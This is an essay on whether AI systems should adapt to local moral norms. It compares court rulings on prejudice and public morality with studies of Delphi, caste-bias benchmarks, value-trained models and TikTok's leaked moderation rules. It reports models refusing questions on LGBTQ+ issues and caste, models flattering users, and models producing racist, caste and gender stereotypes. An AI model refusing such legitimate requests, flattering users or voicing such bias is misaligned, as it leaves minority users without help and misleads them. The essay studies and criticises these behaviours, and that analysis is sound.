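*Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) concerned the custody of a young white girl in Florida. Her mother had custody after the divorce, but her father asked for it when the mother began living with a Black man, Clarence Palmore, whom she soon married. The trial judge found both parents devoted to the child and had no complaint about the new husband. He still gave the father custody, because he thought the girl would suffer from other people's disapproval once she went to school.

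The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Chief Justice Burger, who had written the *Miller* opinion, accepted that racial prejudice existed and might put pressure on the child. He held that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". The trial judge may not have shared the neighbours' prejudice, but he predicted it and acted on the prediction, much as a chatbot might steer the brides towards a quiet dinner to spare them trouble. Under Burger's rule, an official may not do this even with kind intentions. Linda Palmore never regained custody. The father had taken the girl to Texas, and the Florida courts left the matter to a court there.

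*City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) extended the rule beyond race. A Texas city refused a permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. The council cited the attitude of nearby property owners, the fears of elderly neighbors, the risk that pupils at a school across the street would harass the home's residents, and the site's location on a flood plain. Justice Byron White noted that the city would have allowed a nursing home on the same site without a special permit, and that about 30 pupils with intellectual disabilities already attended the school. He held that voters could not order the city to discriminate in this way, so the council could not do so by "deferring to the wishes or objections" of some of them.

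The council's other reasons failed because White could compare the group home with similar buildings. Without such a comparison, officials can hide a forbidden reason behind an acceptable one. The University of New Hampshire, for example, could have cited noise or the cost of security when it banned its gay student group's social events. Instead, as Ball recounts, it told the court in the 1974 case that the ban reflected "the distaste with which homosexual organizations are regarded in the State". The judges treated this admission as evidence that the university was punishing the group for its views. They added that such a rule would also let it suppress atheists or students who drank.

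A ban on bias also depends on what judges call bias. In *Palmore*, the Supreme Court treated disapproval of an interracial family in Florida as prejudice and refused to act on it. Two years later, in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), it upheld Georgia's law against sodomy, treating the presumed belief of most Georgia voters that gay sex was immoral as a moral view that was reason enough for the law. The Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003.

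### Canada moves from tolerance to harm

Canadian judges used to decide obscenity cases by a national community standard, based on what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing. This was more permissive than asking what Canadians would watch themselves, but material could still be ruled obscene because the majority disapproved of it.

In *R. v. Butler* (1992), a case against the owner of a Winnipeg video shop, the Supreme Court of Canada tied tolerance to harm. It held that the government may not impose a standard of sexual morality merely because it reflects a community's conventions. Judges should instead ask how much harm the community would think might follow from people seeing the material, especially harm to women. Miller notes that the Court was following a feminist argument against pornography. It divided sexual material into three groups:

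| Material | How the Court treated it |
|---|---|
| Explicit sex with violence | Almost always obscene |
| Explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanising | Obscene if the risk of harm is substantial |
| Other explicit sex | Generally legal, unless it involves children in its production |

The Court admitted that a direct link between obscenity and harm was hard to prove, but accepted that a reasonable fear of harm was enough to justify the law. The community still judged how serious the risk was, so an official who found gay sex degrading could reach the same result under the new test as before.

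*Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000) concerned a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver that imported much of its stock from the United States. For about fifteen years, customs officers repeatedly held up its parcels, delaying or banning books that general bookshops imported without difficulty. Their manual continued to treat pictures and descriptions of anal sex as obscene after government lawyers had advised that this was wrong.

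The bookshop argued that the *Butler* test itself discriminated against gay people. The majority of the Supreme Court disagreed because the test was based on harm and applied to everyone. It blamed the officials who had applied the test and ruled that they had violated the shop's right to equality. The Court also struck down the rule that made importers prove their books were not obscene, but it left most of the customs system in place. Three judges dissented on this point because they thought Parliament had to replace a system that had failed so badly for so long. When the shop sued again over later seizures, the Supreme Court refused in 2007 to make the government pay the shop's legal costs in advance.

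The majority was probably right that *Butler*'s wording could be applied fairly, but that was little help to a small shop that had to challenge the seizures book by book. The dissenters had the better view of the remedy, because a rule that officials apply in thousands of quick decisions needs checks at that stage as well as in court.

In *R. v. Labaye* (2005), the Court stopped using the community's tolerance to decide whether conduct was indecent. Jean-Paul Labaye ran a private club in Montreal where members met for group sex behind a locked door. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin found the community standard too subjective, since judges had tended to decide by their own sense of what Canadians would accept. Prosecutors now had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the conduct caused harm, or a significant risk of it, in one of three ways:

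- by confronting people with conduct that significantly interferes with their freedom;
- by predisposing others to antisocial behaviour;
- by physically or psychologically injuring the people who take part.

The harm also had to threaten a value that the constitution or a similar basic law recognises, and be serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society. Labaye was acquitted because prosecutors had shown no such harm.

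Two dissenting judges objected that harm was only one measure of what a community may refuse to tolerate, and that the majority had rejected the others without good reason. The objection has some merit, because even *Labaye* requires a moral judgement about which harms count. But the majority took its list of harms from published law, and a defendant can contest the evidence of harm.

Requiring evidence of harm matters more than requiring harm alone. Devlin could have accepted a harm requirement, since he thought immorality harmed society. Under *Butler*, a judge could infer a risk of harm from a reasonable fear, but under *Labaye*, people who think the brides' wedding will weaken the family have to show that it will.

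### How Europe narrowed its margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against dozens of countries and cannot easily apply one moral standard to all of them. It leaves national authorities some room, which it calls the margin of appreciation, to judge local needs and morals.

The leading case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a translation of a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included 26 pages on sex. An English court fined him £50 and ordered the seized copies destroyed. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction, although the book was on sale in many other European countries. It found no uniform European conception of morals and thought that national authorities understood their own society's needs better than international judges could. But it also said that free speech protects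 ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", and that it would supervise how governments used their discretion.

The Court allowed much less room in *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981). Northern Ireland still punished gay sex in private, more than a decade after England had stopped. Police searching Jeffrey Dudgeon's home in Belfast found papers about his sex life and questioned him for over four hours, although prosecutors later decided not to charge him. The British government had proposed changing the law but withdrew the plan after strong local opposition. It told the Court that opinion in Northern Ireland was more conservative than in the rest of the country.

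The judges accepted that this was true and relevant, but still ruled for Dudgeon by 15 votes to 4. The law affected a most intimate part of private life, so the government needed particularly serious reasons for it. Most European countries no longer punished such acts, and Northern Ireland's own authorities had stopped prosecuting consenting men over 21 without evident damage to public morals. The shock or offence others felt could not "on its own warrant the application of penal sanctions".

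In *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), the government relied on majority opinion more directly. Russian courts had fined three activists under regional laws against promoting homosexuality to minors. The activists had held up signs, one of which said that homosexuality was normal. The government argued that most Russians disapproved of homosexuality and resented any display of it. The European Court replied that a minority's rights would mean little if they were "conditional on its being accepted by the majority". It noted that it had used popular support to widen people's rights, but refused to use it to narrow them. It also found no evidence that a sign could change a child's sexual orientation. Russia kept a similar nationwide ban it had adopted in 2013, and extended it to all ages in 2022, the year it left the Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs.

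Under the Court's method, governments may follow local morals on many questions but need much better reasons when a minority's basic rights are at stake. Its weakness is that the judges often look at how many countries already recognise a right before deciding how much discretion to give governments. A minority that is unpopular almost everywhere may get little protection, for the same reason that a national standard may not help the brides. The Court has held that governments must give same-sex couples some form of legal recognition, most fully in *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), but it has not required them to allow same-sex marriage.

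### India's constitutional morality

Section 377 of India's penal code, a British colonial law from 1860, punished sex "against the order of nature". In 2013, the Indian Supreme Court upheld it, partly because gay and transgender people were only "a minuscule fraction of the country's population". The court treated the group's small size as a reason to protect it less, although a small group has the least chance of changing the law by voting.

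Five judges unanimously overruled that decision in *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India* (2018) and legalised consensual gay sex between adults. They distinguished popular morality, meaning what most people currently approve of, from constitutional morality, meaning the constitution's commitments to liberty, equality and dignity. They held that courts must follow the constitution where the two conflict. The phrase "constitutional morality" came from B.R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution and warned in 1948 that constitutional morality was not a natural sentiment and that Indians would have to cultivate it.

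The contrast between popular and constitutional morality is close to Hart's distinction between positive and critical morality, with the constitution supplying the critical part. A written text does not answer the objection about who applies it. Ambedkar was mainly concerned with respect for constitutional procedures, but the judges in *Johar* gave the phrase "constitutional morality" a wider meaning. A few weeks later, the Court used the same idea to open the Sabarimala temple to women of all ages. K.K. Venugopal, then India's attorney general, called it a dangerous weapon because nobody could tell where judges would take it next.

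The Court has since shown that the idea has limits. In *Supriyo v. Union of India* (2023), it held that the constitution contains no right to marry and left the recognition of same-sex marriage to Parliament. The two brides could live together in Delhi without fear of arrest, but the law would not recognise their wedding.

### Three methods applied to *ONE*

In 1957 an appeals court ruled against the magazine *ONE* over its story of a young woman who chooses an older woman over a man. The methods would have had different effects on that court.

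A rule against private bias would have required the judges to ignore the couple's sex and ask whether they would call the story obscene if the young woman had stayed with an older man and the physical contact were the same. They almost certainly would not. But they could still have banned the issue over a poem about sex in public toilets, to which the Post Office had also objected. They might also have denied acting on bias, as the Supreme Court did in *Bowers* almost thirty years later.

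A harm requirement would have applied to the poem too, but the outcome would have depended on the standard of proof. The judges believed that the story promoted lesbianism. American psychiatrists then classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and the federal government treated gay employees as a security risk. A court that needed only a reasonable fear of harm, as in *Butler*, could easily have found one. Under *Labaye*, the government would have had to prove that readers came to harm, and it had no evidence that they had.

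Narrowing deference would have helped only if the judges already recognised that gay readers' rights were at stake. In the 1950s, the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases for the European Court, rejected complaints from gay men about Germany's criminal law. It would probably have rejected a complaint from *ONE* too. Under the later rulings in *Dudgeon* and *Bayev*, the magazine would have won, and the protection would have extended beyond obscenity law to other laws that restricted its readers' lives.

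A strict demand for proof of harm would thus have helped *ONE* most at the time, because judges could have applied it without thinking well of gay people or admitting to prejudice. An advantage of the ban on bias is that outsiders can test for bias by changing the couple and keeping the story the same. Under any of the three rules, postal officials would still have made the first decision and the magazine would have had to sue. It waited more than three years for a final ruling on its October 1954 issue.

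## What happens when AI systems are adapted to local norms?

Delphi, a model that the US-based Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early attempt to teach an AI system one population's moral judgments. Visitors could type in any situation and get a short moral verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

### Delphi, a model of American opinion

Delphi's makers trained an existing language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these judgments came mainly from educated, white Americans paid to label examples online. Delphi's task was to predict what such people would say. On new examples, it matched their judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.

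Visitors soon found that Delphi gave prejudiced answers. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, quotes its answer that "being straight is more morally acceptable than being gay". This came from a feature for comparing two statements, which the institute seems to have switched off. According to another report in the database, Delphi answered "It's okay" about a white man walking towards you at night, but gave a clearly racist answer about a Black man.

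The institute had said that Delphi predicted how an "average" American might judge a situation. Dazed reports that the institute conceded this probably meant majority groups, which it described as "white, heterosexual, able-bodied, housed". According to the Carnegie Council, the institute added a disclaimer to the website within days, and soon afterwards added terms that visitors had to accept.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that more accurate predictions would not make such a model safe. A user who asks Delphi whether something is wrong and reads "it's wrong" has received a moral judgment, even though Delphi's makers called it a description of people's moral views. This objection is partly about wording, since "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong" would be a description.

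Talat and colleagues also object more fundamentally to averaging people's moral judgments. Averaging can work well when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the ox has a true weight and people err in both directions. Talat and colleagues deny that morality is this kind of question. Even someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers should worry about the average, because people who share a prejudice all err in the same direction. Talat and colleagues give the example of the Roma, whom most people in some parts of Europe view with hostility. A model trained on those people's judgments could learn the hostility as common sense. They call averaging "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone vote or argue.

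Delphi's makers came to accept much of this. For their 2025 account, they tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that combined 213 kinds of people with rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was 6.1 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

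The zero is only partly reassuring, because a model can agree that gay people may own property and still rank them below straight people, which was the kind of answer that visitors had complained about. Delphi+, an improved version trained on new judgments of questions that Delphi had got wrong in public use, had an error rate of 0.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model of popular morality needs principles imposed from above to correct prejudices that its raters share.

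### Naming a country or changing the language

Today's chatbots predict different opinions on homosexuality depending on the country named in the prompt. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to estimate, for example, what share of adults in Argentina in 2017 would choose each point on a ten-point scale of how justifiable homosexuality is. Across the values studied, the models represented differences between countries well but changes over time badly. Where opinion moves quickly, a localised chatbot could therefore defer to a standard that the country has already abandoned.

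Models do not always state the local attitudes they can predict. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which used prompts in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, lists attitudes to LGBTQ+ issues among the topics on which safety-trained models often refuse to answer or change the subject. It argues that safety training suppresses cultural knowledge. Such a refusal does not protect, for example, two brides who want to know how their relatives' town will react.

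*FINEST* (2026) printed a more helpful answer about South Korea from an older model. The answer mentioned religious disapproval and the military's ban on gay sex, but also said that attitudes were improving. It gave the legalisation of same-sex marriage as an example of progress, although South Korea had not legalised it.

A model's predictions about a country can also differ from its behaviour there. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared the two for gender roles. When researchers asked who usually works in a field such as medicine in a given country, the models' answers resembled those of people there, but when the models wrote media content in the local language, they favoured men. A developer who only asked the models about local customs would have missed this.

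Changing the language of a prompt can also change which group a model stereotypes. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), models wrote debates about several social issues. When prompted in English, Llama 3 attached 85.5 per cent of its stereotypes about women's rights to Arabs, but when prompted in Hindi, it attached 70.6 per cent of them to Indians. Some stereotypes hardly changed between languages. For example, Arabs received over 80 per cent of those about terrorism in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and language.

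Assigning a model a nationality has less predictable effects. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with American and Chinese participants. On World Values Survey questions, a national persona moved a model's answers more effectively towards those of people from the other country than towards those of people from the model's own. The result was reversed on a questionnaire about moral foundations.

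These studies mostly measure what models say about a population, while the brides need to know whether they will get help. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) comes closer to testing this, though its prompts did not adapt the chatbot to a country. Researchers asked 50 mental health questions three times each in three versions, in which the user said nothing about sexuality, was straight, or was LGBTQIA+. The chatbot gave substantive answers to all 50 questions in every version, so it did not withhold help.

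Some of its answers still treated gay users differently. One reply made general assumptions about how gay men cope with difficulties, although the user had said only that they were gay. Another assured a lesbian, unprompted, that nothing about her identity was a problem. Repeating the test with a country added to the prompt would show whether localisation makes such treatment worse. There is even less evidence about transgender people. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) covers them, but it compares models with human participants and does not compare countries.

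### Caste in models available in India

The evidence on caste is clearer. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested 11 models with questions about people whose group was suggested through typical characteristics instead of named. Some questions did not include enough information to answer, so any firm answer was a guess. A score of zero means that these guesses did not lean towards the stereotype.

| Models | Caste bias score when the text gave too little information |
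|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the highest | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, the lowest open-weight model | 0.49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.15 |

Caste produced more bias than any other characteristic in the study. But when the text contained the answer, the open-weight models' bias scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The models mainly relied on stereotypes when information was missing, which is still a danger when an employer or landlord asks a chatbot about someone it has little information on. Stating the caste openly reduced the bias, but Llama 3.1 8B still scored 0.48 and OpenAI's two open-weight models scored about 0.4.

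*IndiCASA* (2025) found stereotyped responses in every model it tested, but to very different degrees. Its caste bias scores ranged from 17 for Google's small Gemma 3 1B to 33 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion. Such refusals may avoid slurs, but they would also leave a Dalit (a member of a caste once treated as untouchable) without help in reporting discrimination.

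*AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that when DeepSeek V3 filled gaps in sentences, it chose dominant castes such as Brahmins too often and marginalised ones such as Valmikis too rarely. The researchers reduced caste bias in several models, including the Indian model OpenHathi, by correcting the models as they chose words. Some of their examples of harmful output are debatable. In one, a model names the Kshatriyas, the traditional warrior caste, as India's nobility "by virtue of their physical power", which could describe the old hierarchy without endorsing it.

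Most of these are general models that nobody had adapted for India, so their prejudice did not come from deferring to local norms. Keeping a single global model therefore does not prevent local prejudice.

### Training on local values

Developers who train a model on local survey answers usually check whether its answers have moved closer to those of the population. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, also checked how varied the answers remained. They trained six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions in the role of residents whose country, age, sex, class and other traits were specified.

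| Measure | Real people | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much answers differ between people from different countries (0–100) | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| How often they give the commonest human answer | 50% | 39–42% | 46–58% |
| Number of different answers used per question | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |

Training improved the models' match with real people, the usual measure of success, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. But the models' answers for different countries became more alike, which is the opposite of what localisation is for. Nine of the twelve trained versions gave the majority's answer more often than people did.

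The trained models did not always give the majority's answer. When the survey asked how much people trust those of another nationality, 53.8 per cent answered "trust somewhat". After training, nearly all the models answered "do not trust very much" every time, expressing less trust in foreigners than most of the people they were imitating. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that the models defaulted to an option close to most people's opinions. However, the study's scoring gives partial credit for near misses, and always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher.

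One cause may be that a small adjustment cannot change a model's answers for one population without also changing them for others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one model on personas of religious Americans and another on personas of secular Chinese people. The first model's answers shifted upwards on the survey scales for every country, and the second's shifted downwards. The side effects were larger for countries whose values were further from those of the target population. The paper concludes that this training redistributes bias across cultural groups rather than removing it.

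Neither study compares groups within one country, as Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, did for Singapore, where most people are ethnically Chinese and the largest minorities are Malay and Indian. They used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 questions and trained seven open models to predict each group's commonest answer. Average accuracy on combinations of traits that the models had not seen in training rose from 45 to 62 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for an untrained GPT-4.1. The results for four of the groups were:

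| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average error before (% of scale) | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay Muslims | 44.0% | 62.5% | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Indian Hindus | 44.3% | 66.9% | 28.5 | 15.5 |
| Chinese Buddhists | 44.4% | 62.1% | 27.6 | 17.3 |
| Chinese Protestants | 49.4% | 67.0% | 24.2 | 14.4 |

Before training, the models did best for Chinese, young, male and Christian Singaporeans. Training helped every group that the paper lists, and it narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Malay Muslims' average error was 4.1 points larger than Chinese Protestants' before training and 3.4 points larger afterwards, so the gap in the size of errors also narrowed in absolute terms. Tan and colleagues warn that this gap widened, but that is true only of the ratio between the groups' errors, which grew even as errors shrank for everyone.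 However, Malays aged 55 to 64, who were among the worst served before training, gained less in accuracy than any other combination of age and ethnicity.

The study measures how well a model imitates each group, not how it treats them, so a model could predict Malay opinion perfectly and still disparage Malays. Training also reduced or ended the models' refusals to answer questions on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. This helps researchers simulate surveys, but it may remove one of the things that kept a localised chatbot from repeating hostile opinions to a gay user. Tan and colleagues also trained the models on each group's most common answer, which leaves out dissenters within the group.

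Two studies of training models on values in general reached different results. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025) found that models aligned with individual people's values were more prone to harmful behaviour than untuned models, though only slightly riskier than models tuned for other purposes. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) tested 15 values and found that training on positive ones made models safer. Which values a model is trained on may therefore matter more than whether it is adapted at all.

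### TikTok's rules for conservative countries

TikTok's content moderation is the clearest case of a company restricting gay people more than local law required. *TikTok's local moderation guidelines ban pro-LGBT content* (Hern, 2019) reported on leaked rules that the company's moderators had used. According to Dazed, TikTok had general rules, stricter ones for countries with conservative moral codes, and further rules for individual countries.

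The strict rules had a section on homosexuality. PinkNews quotes them as banning "intimate activities (holding hands, touching, kissing) between homosexual lovers". Techdirt's *China-Based TikTok Actively Banning The Gay Away* reports that moderators also had to block news about gay groups, gay characters in television programmes and content about protecting gay people's rights. These bans applied even in some countries where homosexuality had never been illegal. In Turkey, moderators had to remove pictures of same-sex couples holding hands and of adults drinking alcohol, though both activities were legal there.

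ByteDance, TikTok's owner, replied that it had replaced the rules in May 2019 and now took "localised approaches", including local moderators and local policies (The Next Web, 2019). In March 2020, answering questions about other leaked rules, TikTok said that local teams applied a single set of published guidelines (Tubefilter, *TikTok Moderation Guidelines Show Users Were Punished For Political Content*, 2020).

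Local moderators probably know their country better than staff abroad do, and published guidelines let users see what they may post. But in its first reply, ByteDance did not say whether the new local policies still restricted gay content. The leaked documents do not show how many videos moderators removed, so the harm is hard to measure.

### How prejudice gets in

Prejudice can enter a localised system in three ways. The community may already hold it, as in the parts of Europe where most people dislike the Roma. The data or the training may exaggerate it, as when the models that Zhang, Xu and Zhang trained expressed more distrust of foreigners than people did. Or the developer may guess that the community holds it, as when TikTok's strict rules applied one idea of conservative morals to a set of countries whose residents had not necessarily asked for it.

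If a developer only names a country in the prompt, the model has to guess the local norms. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) warns that asking a model to answer "as if" it came from a particular place encourages crude generalisations. For example, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Portrait* that GPT-4o predicted that men value conformity and tradition more than women do, while surveys of people show hardly any difference.

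In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), three models adapted 60 school mathematics problems to different languages and regions. The paper warns that an adaptation may contain stereotypes or customs from the wrong region, and that these are hard for a reviewer to catch when the text is fluent and seems inclusive.

The routes call for different remedies. Suppose that 30 per cent of a town objects to the brides' wedding, but a localised chatbot estimates 70. A confidential survey would reveal the error, and better data or training could correct it. If 70 per cent of the town does object, the chatbot is accurate, and more local data will only make its estimate more certain. The developer then has to decide whether the majority's view should affect the answer at all.

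### Does repetition entrench a norm?

Talat and colleagues also argue that a model that issues moral judgments reinforces the norms it repeats and closes off debate. That would happen only if the model hid disagreement, and people treated its answers as authoritative and changed their beliefs or behaviour as a result.

Several studies support the claim that models hide disagreement. After training on the World Values Survey, for example, models gave far fewer distinct answers than people did. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how this can happen even when a developer consults widely. In one project, 30 community organisations helped to define what makes a public space inclusive, and participants compared thousands of pairs of images. The developers used majority voting to turn the comparisons into training targets. Participants often judged a pair "neutral",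 but the method needed a winner in each pair, so these judgments were dropped. Residents could object to an image the model produced, but they could not object to this rule.

There is less evidence about whether AI systems make prejudice seem authoritative. Some models do present prejudice as fact. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites SHADES, a multilingual test in which models invented pseudo-scientific support for stereotypes. But people don't always defer to a confident answer. Delphi's visitors posted its verdicts on social media and laughed at them. A resident who asks a chatbot for advice in private has no audience to point out its mistakes.

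None of these studies measures whether a localised model changes what people believe. Zhang, Xu and Zhang leave the effects of repeated interaction to future research. The nearest evidence is the Riyadh experiment, where accurate information about neighbours' views weakened a norm. Inaccurate information from a chatbot could plausibly strengthen a norm, but the experiment did not test this. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning residents a localised or a global chatbot for several months, then asking them privately about their own views and their neighbours'.

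Such a trial might also find that chatbots entrench personal opinions more than local ones. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, training models on each of the 15 values made them more inclined to validate and flatter the user. A chatbot like that might encourage the brides to hold their wedding and their neighbour to oppose it, making both sides more certain that they are right.

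## Which limits on deference could protect minorities?

When most of a town really does object to a wedding between two women, the couple need a limit on how far that majority can change the AI system's behavior. A developer could set minimum protections that local norms can't override, give minorities more say in setting those norms, or give users ways to notice a norm's effects and escape them.

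### Kazeev and Phan's floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should stop aiming at whatever people prefer overall. They sort the things a community might want into three tiers:

- Surface conventions, such as language, formality, date formats, holidays and dietary defaults. The system should adapt to these freely.
- Legitimate tradeoffs, such as individualism against collectivism or economic growth against conservation. The system may adapt its advice or set out the range of reasonable views.
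- Floor violations, such as treating bribery as acceptable because it is common. The system should not adapt to these, however popular they are.

The floor has four components, and each has a check that does not depend on popularity:

| Component | What an evaluator compares answers with | What it would do for the two brides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The facts | Rule out a claim that gay parents make their children gay |
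| Competence | Results, judged by the user's own goal | Count a worse wedding plan as a failure |
| Honesty | What the model itself estimates to be true | Rule out pretending that no venue would accept them |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone alike | Rule out helping them to bribe a registrar |

The system chooses the most useful answer that is also accurate, honest and lawful, and refuses if no answer meets all three requirements.

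This limit works well against corruption. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting jobs through personal connections was common. Fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe was never justifiable. A chatbot that followed such norms would help people arrange bribes and favours, which lead officials to apply rules unequally.

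Kazeev and Phan also want the floor to protect gay people. They note that 67 countries criminalise gay sex, and that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. That figure seems to include all adults there, even gay people and others who disagree with the majority. Kazeev and Phan conclude that AI systems must either accommodate the majority view in such places or override it, and they want systems to override it.

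### Where the law itself discriminates

Their floor probably would not protect minorities, because none of its four components is equality. Their idea of lawfulness measures only whether a law is clear, public and the same for everyone, and a law against gay sex can be all three. They say that unjust laws are a separate problem, but their answer mainly concerns laws that require a system to lie or leave something out.

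Accuracy does not settle the matter either, because "two women should not marry" is a moral opinion, not a factual error. Kazeev and Phan treat a value as a legitimate tradeoff if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and a system can follow either side without breaking the floor. They also say that views on gender roles have no external benchmark. Opposition to the wedding could therefore pass their test, though they plainly do not intend that.

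Requiring competence gives the couple more protection. Kazeev and Phan let a system adapt its examples and tone to a local audience, but not its answer. The brides asked for a wedding with guests, so a chatbot that steers them towards a quiet dinner serves their neighbours' goal instead of theirs.

This protection has two gaps. First, a refusal breaks none of the constraints, so a chatbot can wrongly turn the couple away and be merely unhelpful. Second, a competent chatbot serves whoever is asking. In a country where landlords can legally reject two women because they are a couple, a chatbot could write a landlord's polite rejection letter while being accurate, competent, honest and lawful.

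Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, relies on law even more. He would have AI systems learn from legal rules and reasoning, and let developers tune them differently in different countries. He warns that some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion, sex and gender, and finds it concerning that AI could absorb those values. But he responds to the general complaint that law is flawed by saying that people should reform it for everyone, not only for AI.

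That is a good answer for tax law, but a poor one where the law restricts discussion of reform. A chatbot that obeys a ban on explaining gay rights makes the law harder to change. Boeglin more helpfully suggests that where the law leaves a question open, a system could follow the ethical views of its user. The brides would then get full help wherever their ceremony is legal. But he would also consider following the views of the developer or the organisation deploying the system, and if that organisation were a hostile ministry, its views would not help the brides.

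### A human-rights floor

A minimum standard based on human rights could protect minorities where the law does not. The United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants its rights to everyone "without distinction of any kind". A chatbot bound by that principle could not write the landlord's letter, even if the letter was legal.

The declaration's wording is still open to interpretation. It lists race, sex, religion and other grounds of discrimination, but not sexual orientation, and its article on marriage refers to "men and women". It also allows legal limits on rights to meet "the just requirements of morality" in a democratic society, which a government could use to reinstate the local standard. Later rulings have filled some of these gaps. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted "sex" in a later treaty's ban on discrimination to include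 sexual orientation. A developer that wants to protect gay users should therefore name them in the floor rather than rely on the 1948 text.

It should also test whether the model keeps to the floor. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of the declaration's rights, and translated them into seven other languages. Another model scored eleven models' written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

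Models endorsed restrictions on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also endorsed restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than on political and civil ones. Telling a model that it was a "staunch defender of government authority" raised its scores substantially compared with telling it to defend individual rights.

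Endorsing a restriction is sometimes justified, as when a government has to clear people from a flood zone, but the right answer should not depend on the language of the question. Machine translation may explain part of the difference between languages. The scenarios also concern "people" in general, so the study does not show whether models defend a minority's rights less firmly than a majority's. Its results still point to a risk in localisation, which usually changes both the language and the hidden instructions.

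### Is any floor neutral?

Critics can object that such a floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment, and that a company that imposes it everywhere presents its own culture as universal. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of the floor comes from a tradition. They reply that the important difference is that people can check each value without asking what the population prefers. Accuracy depends on reality, competence on results, honesty on what the speaker believes, and lawfulness on how predictably rules apply.

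The reply is strong for accuracy. It is weaker for lawfulness, because measuring how predictable a legal system is would not show how much predictability should matter. It fails completely for equality, because no experiment can show that two brides deserve the same help as a bride and groom. A minimum standard that protects minorities is therefore more open to this objection than the one Kazeev and Phan propose.

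Equality needs a different defence, which is that the brides and the residents who would come to their wedding belong to the town's culture as much as their neighbours do. A critic who calls equal treatment foreign to the town is counting only the majority's view as local. Someone still has to write the minimum standards, and may write them badly. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing them in successive versions, with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge them.

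### Letting the public write the principles

A developer can also ask the public to write the rules. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles from members of the American public.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the country's population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Together they cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, which left 275 statements. They selected those with broad support and turned them into 75 principles.

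To test the result, the team trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's principles and the other used those Anthropic had published for its Claude models. The first model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, and did about as well as the second in maths and language.

The public's principles also protected gay people more explicitly. They called for acceptance of people of different "sexual orientations" and ruled out discrimination by "sexual preference". Anthropic's principles, which drew partly on the Universal Declaration, listed religion, opinion, birth and other grounds but did not mention sexual orientation. Anthropic's also favoured answers unlikely to offend "a non-western cultural tradition of any sort", which could lead a model to discourage the brides.

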